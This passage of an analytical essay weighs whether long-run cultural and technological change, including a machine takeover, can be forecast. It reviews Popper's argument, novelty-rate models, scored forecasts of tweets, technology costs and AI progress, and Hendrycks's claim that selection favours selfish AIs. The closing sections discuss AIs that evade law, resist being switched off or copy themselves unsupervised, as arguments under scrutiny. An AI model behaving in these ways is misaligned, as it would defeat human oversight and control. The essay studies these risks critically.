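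In a related point about Marxism, Gordon says we might know that capitalism is doomed even if we cannot know everything important about the future. He says Popper has an obvious rejoinder, but leaves the reader to work out what it is and why it fails. The rejoinder is presumably that some future discovery might save capitalism. It fails if the Marxist has a sound law, because the law would already rule out such a discovery. But then the Marxist needs evidence that the law holds whatever people discover, and no record of the past can easily supply that.

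A forecaster can try to avoid having to allow for unknown inventions by adding "under normal conditions". Macdonald (1995), in *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism*, cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen's example of a theory that societies tend to develop their productive forces. A meteor that destroyed humanity would not refute that theory. Making an exception for meteors is reasonable because they are rare and have nothing to do with the theory. Making one for inventions does not help much, because they are part of the normal working of culture. A forecast that machines will prevail unless someone invents something that stops them is hard to refute but of little use for planning.

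In *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, Marcuse (1959) thought that Popper had declared historicism dead too early. He argued that knowledge affects history only when a society accepts it, and that acceptance depends on the society's needs and capabilities, which show observable trends. The wheeled figurines of ancient Mexico support his argument, since their makers knew of the wheel but apparently did not build carts. A forecaster who understood what Mexicans needed to transport, and that they had no draught animals, might have predicted this. But Marcuse's argument works best for inventions that meet an existing need, and many inventions create new needs.

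### Predicting a solution without knowing it

Gordon notes that people who expected television at the start of the twentieth century did not know how to build one. They could describe what the invention would do without describing how it would work. Forecasts of this kind avoid the problem of the wheel, and some have good grounds. Before the Wright brothers flew, people knew from birds that something heavier than air could fly.

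People can know that a solution is possible without knowing when it will arrive. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. Physicists already knew from the Sun that fusion was possible, but in 1975 no reactor produced usable power. To learn how often such forecasts succeed, we would have to check the record of technology forecasts.

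Forecasting memetic selection also requires more detail than forecasting an invention. "People will be able to see distant events at home" correctly describes television, but it doesn't specify whether a set will cost a week's wages or a year's, or whether anyone can broadcast or only a few licensed companies. Those details determine which memes television helps, so someone who knew in 1900 that television was coming would still not have known whether it would favour local songs or national ones.

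### Outsiders and readers

Popper's proof applies only to predicting one's own future results, so an outsider may still be able to predict them. A teacher who knows the proof of a theorem can predict what a bright pupil will find. A Spaniard landing in Mexico in 1519 could have predicted that ironworking would spread there, but people who had never encountered smelting could not. An engineer who knows about a company's unreleased product has a similar advantage over the public, usually for a few years at most.

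However, nobody is outside human culture as a whole. Outsiders who publish their forecasts also give insiders something new to react to. McDonough argues that Marx did this by explaining the weaknesses of capitalism to capitalists, who could then change their practices to prevent the revolution he predicted.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for reactions of this kind, as the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* in 1954, and Herbert Simon showed in a paper on election predictions the same year. Suppose that a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but loses half a point for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%. A pollster who publishes 60% will be wrong, because the candidate will get 55%, but a published forecast of 56.7% will be right, because it lowers the candidate's share by about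 3.3 points. At least one such accurate forecast must exist when the outcome varies continuously with the forecast and both lie within the same fixed range.

The pollster has to know how voters react, though, and the result fails when the reaction is all or nothing. If capitalists make reforms whenever the forecast is "revolution" and carry on as before whenever it is "no revolution", both forecasts turn out wrong. A published probability may still work. If the actual chance of revolution falls steadily from 100% to 0% as the published chance rises from 0% to 100%, a forecast of 50% matches the actual chance, but it is also the least informative forecast possible.

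### When people can change the outcome

People can make a forecast wrong without ever reading it. In *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be*, Ćirković and Walker (2021) argue that intentional action will make the universe as a whole less predictable, because technology lets intentional action affect more and more of it, and whatever intentional action can affect is harder to predict than the rest. They call this conclusion the "pessimistic meta-induction".

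Ćirković and Walker's main example is Halley's Comet. In 1945 astronomers could forecast its closest approach to the Sun in 1986 with great confidence. A forecast made in 2020 for the next approach, on 28 July 2061, covers the same number of years and relies on better instruments. Ćirković and Walker trust it less because the chance that someone will knock the comet off course, though tiny, is greater than it was in 1945. Many countries and companies may be able to do this by 2061, and the paper imagines a Society for Thwarting Astronomical Predictions that does it on purpose.

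Climate change is a more practical example. According to Ćirković and Walker, projected temperatures for 2100 vary more with assumptions about what people will do than with the choice of physical model. Climate scientists describe five possible paths for society but don't assign them probabilities. If each path had a 1% chance of being accurate, there would be a 95% chance that none of them was.

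They apply the argument to selection too. They think evolution in a stable or slowly changing ecosystem is highly predictable, but that deliberate changes come so fast that they upset any calculation of fitness. Genetic engineering could also produce organisms with forms that natural selection would never have reached.

The argument's weak point is its claim that intentional action reduces predictability. Ćirković and Walker support it by comparing the record of the natural sciences with that of the social sciences, without trying to explain the difference. But people often use control to make things more predictable. The temperature of a room with a thermostat is easier to forecast than the temperature outside, and a railway timetable is a forecast that staff work to make true. Skill can also make an outcome predictable even when the steps leading to it are not. A chess novice playing a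 grandmaster cannot foresee the grandmaster's moves but can safely predict who will win.

These examples work because someone controls the outcome, has a known and stable aim, and faces no equally capable opponent. When many people with different aims compete, as they do over which memes spread, growing technological power probably makes prediction harder. Ćirković and Walker accept that the effect could reverse. They write that social scientists would become very good at predicting the future if a party that forbade all innovation took power everywhere.

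They also respond to the objection that they are making a forecast themselves. Their argument depends on the prediction that technology will keep advancing, which they say is too vague to conflict with their conclusion. Popper's argument needs a similar prediction, since step 1 applies to the future only if knowledge keeps influencing history. Both arguments therefore rely on one very general forecast about technology while casting doubt on detailed ones.

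### Possibilities that nobody can list

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman denies that anyone can list the candidates for the next invention and give each a probability. *Distilling the Essence of an Evolutionary Process* (Gabora and Aerts, 2005) quotes a 1999 passage in which he complained that the theory of memes cannot account for where new memes come from. In his own account, inventions recombine existing things. The Wright brothers' aeroplane combined an airfoil, a light engine, bicycle wheels and a propeller. There are 210 ways to choose four items from a stock of ten, but about 3.9 million ways to choose four from a hundred, so invention gets easier as the stock grows.

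Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) argue in *No Entailing Laws, but Enablement in the Evolution of the Biosphere* that no computer could list all the possible combinations, even in principle. We can assign probabilities to the results of 10,000 coin tosses because we can describe every possible sequence of heads and tails beforehand. But nobody can describe every possible use of a screwdriver, because the uses depend on things that may not exist yet. The same applies to living things. Kauffman's favourite example is the swim bladder, which fish use to control their buoyancy and which he traces to the lungs of earlier fish. Once swim bladders existed, other organisms could evolve to live inside them, a way of life that no biologist studying the early lungs could have listed as a possibility.

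A forecaster can respond to Kauffman's argument by ending a list of possibilities with "anything else". The argument does not prevent the forecaster from giving that entry a probability, but the entry contains no information about what would follow if something unlisted happened.

For digital memes, a complete list is possible in principle. A one-megabyte file has eight million bits, so there are 2 to the power of eight million possible files of that size, including every program and design that would fit. The list is useless for forecasting because it does not show what any file does or how fit it is, and a file's fitness depends on the machines, people and other files around it. The lack of a list therefore seems to be a smaller obstacle than Kauffman suggests.

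### Forecasting the rate of novelty

Statisticians have a way of putting a number on "anything else". Sandy Zabell's *Predicting the Unpredictable* (1992) deals with a problem familiar to naturalists, who may want to know how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a species they have never seen. Under certain assumptions, the answer after n observations is:

P(new kind) = θ ÷ (θ + n)

The number θ measures how readily new kinds appear. One way to picture the rule is as a version of Pólya's urn that starts with only a black ball. This ball is θ times as heavy as an ordinary one, and a ball's chance of being drawn is proportional to its weight. When the black ball is drawn, it goes back with a ball of a new colour. Any other ball goes back with one more of its own colour, as before. After n draws, the urn contains the black ball and n coloured balls, so the chance of drawing the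 black ball next is θ ÷ (θ + n).

Suppose that θ is 10 and there have been 990 observations. The chance that the next one is new is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%. Each further observation lowers the chance slightly, and by the end of the next thousand it has fallen to about 0.5%. Adding up the thousand chances gives:

10/1,000 + 10/1,001 + … + 10/1,999 ≈ 10 × ln 2 ≈ 6.9

The forecaster should therefore expect about seven new kinds, and the number will be between 3 and 12 about 94% of the time. They can estimate θ from the past record. If θ is 10, the first 990 observations should have produced about 47 kinds, so someone who counted about that many could have estimated θ at about 10. The forecast is easy to test, and it doesn't require anyone to describe a new kind in advance.

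This is a good answer to anyone who thinks unknown inventions rule out numerical estimates altogether. However, the rule assumes, among other things, that the order of the observations carries no information. That assumption is reasonable for a naturalist who takes random samples from a stable forest, but doubtful for technology, where one invention makes others possible.

In *The Dynamics of Correlated Novelties* (2014), Tria, Loreto, Servedio and Strogatz changed the urn to allow for this. The first time a colour comes up, several balls in colours never seen before go into the urn, so each novelty makes others possible. Depending on how many balls go in, the number of kinds can grow roughly as a power of the number of observations, which is faster than the logarithmic growth under Zabell's rule. Tria and colleagues compared their model with records of the words in books, the songs people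 listened to online, edits to Wikipedia pages and the tags people gave to web pages.

The choice of urn greatly affects long forecasts. Suppose two forecasters have both seen 47 kinds in 990 observations. One uses Zabell's rule, and the other assumes that the number of kinds grows as the square root of the number of observations.

| Forecast | Zabell's rule with θ = 10 | Square-root growth |
|---|---|---|
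| New kinds in the next 1,000 observations | 7 | 20 |
| Total kinds after 1,000,000 observations | 116 | about 1,500 |

The forecasters could settle their disagreement about the next thousand observations fairly soon, and they could also look at how the count grew during the first 990. But they have to assume that the pattern of growth does not change to make the longer forecast.

The forecast also depends on what counts as a kind. Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, studied United States patents from 1790 to 2010 using the patent office's technology codes. New codes had become much rarer, but inventors kept producing new combinations of codes at a steady rate. Whether novelty appears to be running out therefore depends on whether one counts codes or combinations.

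### Novelties that change everyone else's fitness

Even a correct forecast that seven new kinds of meme will appear leaves out what matters most for the long-run outcome, which is whether any of them changes the fitness of everything else. The forecast would be equally correct if the seven were all ringtones or if they were six ringtones and a printing press, even though the printing press would change how well other memes spread.

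Let q be the chance that a new kind has such an effect. The chance that at least one such kind appears in the next thousand observations is about 7% if q is 1%, and about 50% if q is 10%. The forecaster can try to estimate q from the 47 kinds already seen, but even if none of them changed the others' fitness, q could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The chance of at least one such kind in the next thousand observations could then be anything from zero to about 35%. More history would narrow this range only if q has stayed the same.

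Inventions also change what people want, a feedback that the urns leave out. In *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, Winters and Charbonneau (2025) model a society's technology and its needs as two strings of ones and zeros. The better the strings match, the more effective the technology is. A society with the technology 1011 and the needs 1011 has a perfect match and receives four units of resources. If it acquires a further need, so that its needs become 10111, the match falls to 80% and resources fall to 3.2. Once its technology also becomes 10111, resources rise to five.

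As in the two-channel example, a technology can become less effective without changing, but here the society itself changes its environment. In Harris's model, future designs determine the winner, whereas in this model the standard those designs have to meet also changes.

Winters and Charbonneau varied how far selection, as opposed to chance, governed changes in each string, and ran 1,000 simulations for each combination. The society used up its resources and stopped changing in the vast majority of cases. Unlimited growth was rare, depended on chance events in each run, and occurred only when selection acted strongly enough on both technology and needs. The strings are too drastic a simplification to show how often real societies stagnate, but the results do mean that a steady supply of novelty, which is built into both urns, needs its own explanation.

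A forecaster can still include disruptive inventions in the calculation by treating them as random shocks. Return to the meme that starts at 1% and has a 5% advantage. Suppose that an invention that alters this advantage arrives once every 50 rounds on average, and that each one raises or lowers the advantage by about three percentage points with equal probability. An invention's effect accumulates over all the rounds that follow it. If r is the number of such inventions per round and s is the size of each shift in the logarithm of relative fitness, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the ratio between the two memes after T rounds is:

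s × √(rT³ ÷ 3)

With r at 0.02 and s at 0.03, the standard deviation is about 0.87 after 50 rounds and 2.45 after 100. Without any inventions, the meme would have 10% of the population after 50 rounds and 57% after 100. One standard deviation either way gives a range of 5% to 22% after 50 rounds and 10% to 94% after 100.

The forecast for round 50 is still useful, but the one for round 100 rules out very little. Doubling the time ahead multiplies the standard deviation by about 2.8, while it only doubles the error from a constant mistake in fitness. Both forecast ranges depend on r and s, which the forecaster has to estimate from past inventions, so the ranges will be too narrow if a future invention has a larger effect than any of those.

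## Scoring past forecasts

To test estimates based on the past, we have to compare forecasts that people or models made with what happened. A good long-run record would count against the intractability thesis. Researchers have scored forecasts of how far a link spreads in a month, what a technology costs 20 years later and which countries acquire nuclear weapons within 25 years. Hardly any scored forecasts extend beyond 25 years.

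### How far a tweet spreads

If memes are predictable anywhere, they should be predictable on online platforms, which keep nearly complete records of who copied what and when. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict, before anyone had retweeted a link, how many retweets it would get. They used 852 million tweets from February 2015, fitting their models to the first three weeks and testing them on the final week.

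Each model's score was its R², the share of the variation in retweets that it accounts for. A model that is always right scores 1, and one that predicts the average every time scores 0. Models that used only the content, including its topic and how well the same link had done before, stayed below 0.05. Basic facts about the sender, such as the number of followers, brought R² close to 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets that the sender's earlier tweets had received raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for tweets with complete data. That average, a fact about the sender rather than the meme, was the best predictor of a meme's success and did almost as well as all the other figures combined.

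The unexplained half could be due to hidden variables or to chance. To separate them, Martin and colleagues simulated links spreading through a network of seven million users. Each user who received a link had a fixed chance of passing it to each neighbour. The forecaster knew who started each cascade and exactly how contagious each link was. When all links were equally contagious, R² reached about 0.93. When contagiousness varied by 15% between links, R² fell to 0.60, probably because variation produces more links that are highly contagious, and their cascades are larger and much more erratic.

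Imperfect knowledge lowered the score further. When all links were equally contagious, increasing the error in the forecaster's estimate of contagiousness from 20% to 30% cut R² from 0.8 to below 0.6.

Martin and colleagues conclude that the realistic limits on prediction are close to what their models achieved. That is plausible but depends on how closely the simulation resembles Twitter, and they acknowledge that it leaves out clusters of friends and limited attention. R² is also sensitive to a few enormous cascades. The simulation is better evidence for the narrower claim that chance alone can account for 40% of the variation when no variable is hidden.

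### Waiting for the first five adopters

Forecasting becomes much easier once a meme has started to spread. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) points out that predicting a cascade's final size from its early spread is a badly posed problem because almost all cascades are small. It proposes asking instead whether a cascade that has reached a given size will grow beyond the median final size of cascades that got that far, which is equivalent to asking whether it will double.

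*Predictability of Popularity* (Shulman, Sharma and Cosley, 2016) tested predictions of popularity for songs on Last.fm, photos on Flickr, books on Goodreads and links on Twitter. The models used data on the first five people to adopt an item to predict whether it would be in the more popular half after 28 days (ten for Twitter). They were right 73% of the time on Goodreads, 75% on Flickr, 81% on Last.fm and 83% on Twitter, compared with 50% for random guessing.

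Nearly all of this success came from speed. A model given only the time an item took to reach its fifth adopter was right more than 70% of the time on every platform. Models that used only timing also transferred well, losing no more than about five percentage points of accuracy when Shulman and colleagues trained them on one platform and tested them on another. Facts about the adopters and their friends did not transfer. Of 25 features, 12 were associated with higher popularity on some platforms and lower popularity on others. For example, items whose early adopters were closely connected did better on Flickr but worse on Last.fm.

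Shulman and colleagues then compared only items that had reached five adopters in about the same time. Accuracy fell below 65% on all three platforms that had enough data.

A forecaster who waits can do well, as with Pólya's urn, but mostly because memes that are spreading fast tend to keep spreading. Early speed may reflect quality, or the kind of lucky start that made song rankings differ across Salganik's eight music worlds. The method doesn't work for a meme that hasn't been launched. The bar for success is also low, since most items that reached five adopters ended up with fewer than 20.

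### Limits measured elsewhere

In *Predictability of Complex Systems*, Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) review attempts to measure the limits of prediction in fields from epidemics to music. They find that there is no unified way to measure predictability and that existing methods work poorly when the process itself changes over time. Anyone forecasting culture over a century has to expect such changes.

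Measured limits on prediction vary widely. In one project, 160 teams used data on more than 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, to predict outcomes for the child and family at age 15. The best R² was about 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades, and no higher than 0.06 for four other outcomes, such as eviction. By contrast, phone records from Haiti suggest that an ideal algorithm could predict people's movements with about 80% accuracy, even after the 2010 earthquake, because they kept returning to a few familiar places.

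A forecast of a quantity that rarely falls can also score well without predicting how much the quantity will grow. One model predicted scientists' future h-index (the largest number h such that h of a scientist's papers have at least h citations each) with an R² typically above 0.75. But an h-index never falls, so its future value includes its present one. According to Xu and colleagues, Penner and colleagues replaced the real growth in the index with random growth, and the model scored about as well. When they used it to predict only the increase, its score dropped sharply. Forecasts of how much text or software machines will store could score well for the same reason, because people rarely delete most of what they have saved.

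Research on economic growth suggests a way to tell when a forecast deserves trust. Researchers grouped countries by income and the sophistication of their exports, then looked at what happened to countries that had once been in the same position. Countries that started from some positions moved in similar directions, while those that started from others scattered. A forecasting method based on these comparisons had five-year errors about 25% smaller than the International Monetary Fund's. One could test a forecast about memes in the same way, by checking whether similar past cases ended alike, but there are no past cases of a takeover by machines.

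### Forecasting what a technology will cost

Forecasts of technology costs extend much further ahead than forecasts of retweets, and they have a better record. Adjusted for inflation, the price of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013. The price of coal fluctuated for 150 years without a long-run trend, while nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) examines how far forecasters could have relied on such trends.

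They model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and it is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The random shocks accumulate, so a bad year raises all later costs instead of causing a temporary departure from a fixed trend line.

To make a forecast, one averages the last m yearly changes to estimate μ, then extends that trend τ years ahead. The forecast can go wrong for two reasons. If K is the standard deviation of one year's shock, the shocks that accumulate over τ years add K²τ to the expected squared error. The estimate of μ is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecast repeats that mistake every year, which adds K²τ²/m. The total is:

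expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The table applies this to a technology whose yearly shocks are about 10% (K = 0.1). An error of "×1.5" means the true cost typically differs from the forecast by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

| Years ahead | Typical error with m = 5 | With m = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ×1.1 | ×1.1 |
| 5 | ×1.4 | ×1.3 |
| 10 | ×1.7 | ×1.5 |
| 20 | ×2.7 | ×2.0 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the cost records of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. For each past year, they forecast the later years from the five most recent yearly changes, making 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next. After they added a parameter for this carry-over, the formula fitted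 the whole distribution of errors well.

This result is evidence against applying the pessimistic model of disruptive inventions to costs. Doubling the horizon multiplies the standard deviation of the error by about 2.8 in that model, but by at most 2 in Farmer and Lafond's formula. Their errors also shrank as they used more history, up to 16 years, which suggests that old trends stayed relevant. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to ruin the forecasts.

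The test somewhat overstates how well a forecaster could have done. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over their whole record, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop. Farmer and Lafond also chose the carry-over parameter to match the same errors they then used it to explain, although a single parameter is unlikely to fit more than 6,000 errors by chance. At the longest horizons, progress tended to be slower than forecast.

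Agreement between different methods is weaker support for a forecast than it looks. Wright's law relates cost to the total number of units produced so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares its forecasts with those based on a trend over time. In the vast majority of cases, both were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### Why costs are easier to forecast than designs

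A cost trend can continue while the designs behind it keep changing. Suppose 25 teams working on solar cells each cut their costs by an average of 10% a year, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If their results are independent, the average cut across all the teams has a standard deviation of only two points. A forecaster can then expect an average cut of between about 6% and 14%, but has only a 1 in 25 chance of naming the team that will do best.

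On Twitter, too, average outcomes have been easier to predict than individual ones. In earlier work that Martin and colleagues cite, a model explained only about a third of the variation in size between individual cascades. But its average predicted sizes closely matched the average actual sizes, with an R² of about 0.98.

Averaging does not remove shocks that affect every team. If a quarter of the variance in the example comes from something all the teams share, such as the price of silicon, the standard deviation of the average rises to 5.3 points. Adding more teams cannot bring it below 5 points.

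A usable forecast can still have a very wide range. Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of data to forecast that solar modules would keep getting about 10% cheaper each year, but they also gave roughly a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Their figures imply a median 2030 price of about $0.15 per watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to more than $1.

The same method gives the odds that one technology will become cheaper than another. If a rival costs a third as much as solar and its price never changes, solar has a 50% chance of being cheaper after 11 years and, by my calculation from the same figures, about a 78% chance after 20. This is the closest the literature comes to a tested forecast of one technology overtaking another, but it covers price, not adoption.

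Adoption has been harder to predict. Farmer and Lafond noted that, if growth continued at its past rate, solar could supply 20% of the energy people use by 2027. They gave no error range and warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. They compared this with an optimistic International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels generate 16% of electricity by 2050. Solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and a much smaller part of all energy, so the extrapolation was far too fast, while the agency's scenario now looks too slow. These errors are more relevant to a takeover forecast than the good record on costs, because a takeover forecast is about shares.

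### Experts on world politics

Most questions that matter to a takeover forecast have no clean cost series to extrapolate from, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. Expert judgement has a mixed record even on technology. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) ran the best long-range test of political judgement, reported in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. They scored probabilities that specialists and generalists had given in 1988 and 1997 for events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. To give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, they chose two things that change slowly and rarely: which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie. Specialists did better than generalists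 on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

A forecaster can score well on rare events without knowing much. Suppose 5% of the countries on a list acquire nuclear weapons within 25 years. Someone who has no idea which countries will do so can give every country a 5% chance and get an average squared error of only 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a companion paper, therefore also measures discrimination, the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to a case where it did not. Perfect discrimination scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5, so the forecaster who says 5% for everything scores 0.5. The specialists on nuclear weapons did better at every threshold a decision-maker might set for acting on a forecast. On borders, which group did better could depend on the threshold.

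One plausible explanation is that a nuclear weapons programme takes years of preparation that outsiders can partly observe, while borders can change within months of a government's collapse, as they did in the Soviet Union in 1991. Either way, the results contradict the claim that forecasts over decades are always worthless. If the explanation is right, events that need long and visible preparation may be easier to forecast. A machine takeover might need such preparation, since factories and power stations take years to build, but a decision to hand control to software might not.

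### Forecasts about AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Some of the questions extended to 2100. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute scored the forecasts whose target dates had passed.

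Both groups had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Superforecasters had given a 7% to 20% chance, and specialists a 21% to 44% chance, to the scores that AI reached by 2025 on three standard tests of language models. The largest error was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. The median specialist had expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025.

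The same forecasters expected faster progress than occurred on some climate technologies, including the removal of carbon dioxide from the air, so they are not always too cautious about technology. Overall, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. People's accuracy on short-run questions also had little relation to whether they thought the risk of human extinction was high or low. Short-run scores therefore cannot show which group to believe about 2100.

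*the promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, a forum post about another set of tournament results, argues that long-range forecasts are closer to opinion polls than to predictions because they depend on a growing number of conditions, any of which may change. If an outcome needs ten independent steps and each has a 90% chance, the outcome has a 35% chance. That figure falls to 20% if each step has an 85% chance and rises to 60% if each has a 95% chance. This calculation applies only when every step is necessary. If there are several routes to the same outcome, as there may be for machines, a mistake about one route matters less.

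### The defence of futurists

Some reviewers think futurists have done better than their reputation suggests. In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research published *Scoring the Big Three's Predictive Performance*, which graded more than 400 predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Of the unambiguous predictions, Asimov and Clarke got a little under half right and Heinlein about a quarter. Holden Karnofsky, who had commissioned the review, argued in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* that the results give no reason to dismiss long-range forecasting.

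Whether 45% is a good score depends on how surprising the predictions were. It would be excellent for events that each had a 5% chance and poor for events that everyone expected. The writers rarely gave probabilities, so the graders had to judge the difficulty decades later, when they already knew the answers. Scores also depend on how strictly the predictions are graded. In a reply, *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, the programmer Dan Luu graded a different set of well-known futurists and found that most were right about 10% of the time or less.

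The best individual cases concern AI. In 1998 Moravec predicted that cheap computers would match the processing power of the human brain in the 2020s. Before 2010, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, was predicting human-level AI around 2028. Many specialists at the time thought that human-level AI was impossible or that no one could predict when it would arrive. Recent progress has made Moravec and Legg look far more perceptive than those specialists.

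However, we remember these two because of how things turned out. If 50 people had each picked one of the century's ten decades at random, there is a 97% chance that at least two would have picked the right one. To test for skill, we would have to choose the forecasters before knowing the outcome and count all their predictions. For example, Moravec also expected general-purpose robots about as intelligent as a lizard to be common by about 2010, and they were not.

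There is still good reason to give both of them more credit than lucky guessers. They reasoned from the falling cost of computing, the kind of aggregate trend that Farmer and Lafond found fairly reliable, and growth in computing power turned out to be central to AI's progress. Neither needed to foresee the design of today's language models. But they could not infer from the trend alone how much computing power would be enough, or whether anyone would find a design that could use it. They were betting on both, and two successes are too few to show how often such bets succeed.

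### Forecasts that nobody can score

Many long-range forecasts are left out of accuracy records because nobody can tell whether they came true. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gives examples from the 1970s and 1980. One forecast was that a satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a brief peak would count. Open Philanthropy adds that even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if the information is secret or if the agency that published a statistic has stopped collecting it.

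Precise forecasts of totals that change slowly can be easy to check and quite accurate. Another of the examples is a 1980 forecast that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was only about 4% too high. Most of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980, and the number of births changes slowly.

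Most takeover forecasts are vague. Butler's claim that machine supremacy was "simply a question of time" has no deadline, so it can never be shown to be wrong. Tyler's expectation that the change might come surprisingly quickly has no deadline either. Moravec's "within the next century" has one, but not until the 2080s. Recent scenarios such as AI 2027 give dates for particular events, so they are much easier to check.

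Even when forecasts are clear, collecting enough of them to judge a forecaster takes a long time. Suppose someone makes ten forecasts for 30 years ahead and gives each a 90% chance. If such forecasts really come true only 70% of the time, there is still about a 15% chance that nine or more will succeed, making the forecaster look well calibrated. Reliably telling a 70% success rate from a 90% one takes many more forecasts, all at least 30 years old. Forecasts made in the same year also depend on the same wars and inventions, so a hundred of them may provide much less information than a hundred independent ones.

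Farmer and Lafond's collection of technology costs offers little evidence about long-range forecasts. Only five of its 53 records are long enough to test a 30-year forecast made with their method, and only one, the cost of milk in the United States, can test a forecast of more than 34 years.

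## Judging the argument that selection will favour machines

Hardly any scored forecasts extend far enough to support a prediction of machine takeover, so anyone who predicts a takeover has to rely on an argument about how selection works. The best-known modern version of that argument comes from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. If it is sound, a forecaster can predict the direction of change without knowing what anyone will invent, and the case against forecasting applies only to dates and details.

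### Three conditions for selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, borrows three conditions for natural selection from Richard Lewontin:

- Variation: individuals differ from each other.
- Retention, or heredity: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants leave more copies than others.

AI systems seem to meet all three conditions for selection. Companies, armies and private users want different things from AI, so there will be many kinds. Developers build new systems from the designs, code and training data of old ones. They also copy the systems that sell and drop the rest.

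These conditions guarantee that shares will change, but they don't determine whose will grow. Hendrycks therefore needs a second premise, that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. An agent is "selfish" in this sense if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will usually do better for its owner, and competitors will imitate it. An AI that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. Cooperation among similar AIs also counts as selfish, because it spreads the information they share. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, and that humans are unlikely by default to keep control over which AIs are fittest.

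This is a forecast about traits, like Dawkins's prediction about "sake", and does not depend on which company or design wins. Hendrycks defends making it before anyone knows how future AI will work by pointing out that people predicted eclipses before they understood gravity. But eclipses are repetitive, as Popper noted, and astronomers had kept records of them for centuries. Nobody has a record of earlier AI populations, so Hendrycks relies on examples from living things, such as male lions that kill cubs fathered by their rivals.

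Hendrycks also offers some evidence from AI. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The deep-learning systems that replaced such programs are far more capable but far harder to understand, and Hendrycks blames competition for this loss of transparency. The trend is real, but a system can become harder to understand without becoming more selfish.

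The forecast also depends on whether companies and countries cooperate, and nobody can measure such future decisions. Hendrycks writes that the basic conditions make evolution by natural selection certain and leave only the intensity of the pressure in doubt, but he gives no figure for that intensity. He thinks companies and countries could remove much of the pressure by cooperating on an unprecedented scale, and he urges them to do so.

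### Dogs, cats and airlines

Dog breeding meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. Dogs vary, they resemble their parents, and some have more offspring than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), use this example to argue that Hendrycks's conclusion does not follow. They accept that AI systems meet the three conditions, but think Hendrycks shifts from a broad sense of "natural selection", which includes breeding, to a narrow one, which covers only blind selection.

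Boudry and Friederich separate the two senses using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces. This places a process along several dimensions, rather than asking whether it is Darwinian. The dimensions include how closely copies resemble their originals, how smoothly fitness changes as a design changes, and how far success depends on an individual's features rather than luck. Bacteria in the wild are close to the standard case on most of these. AI development is further from it, because companies borrow from each other, which tangles the lines of descent, and designers make large leaps instead of small random changes. Most importantly for Boudry and Friederich, the people who choose between designs have some idea of what they will get.

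Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Animals that escape and breed by themselves have "gone feral", and an AI system would go feral if it made copies of itself without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that many generations of competition between feral AIs could produce agents that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They also warn that domesticated AI can be dangerous, since an army might select AI weapons for lethality, much as breeders selected some dogs for fighting.

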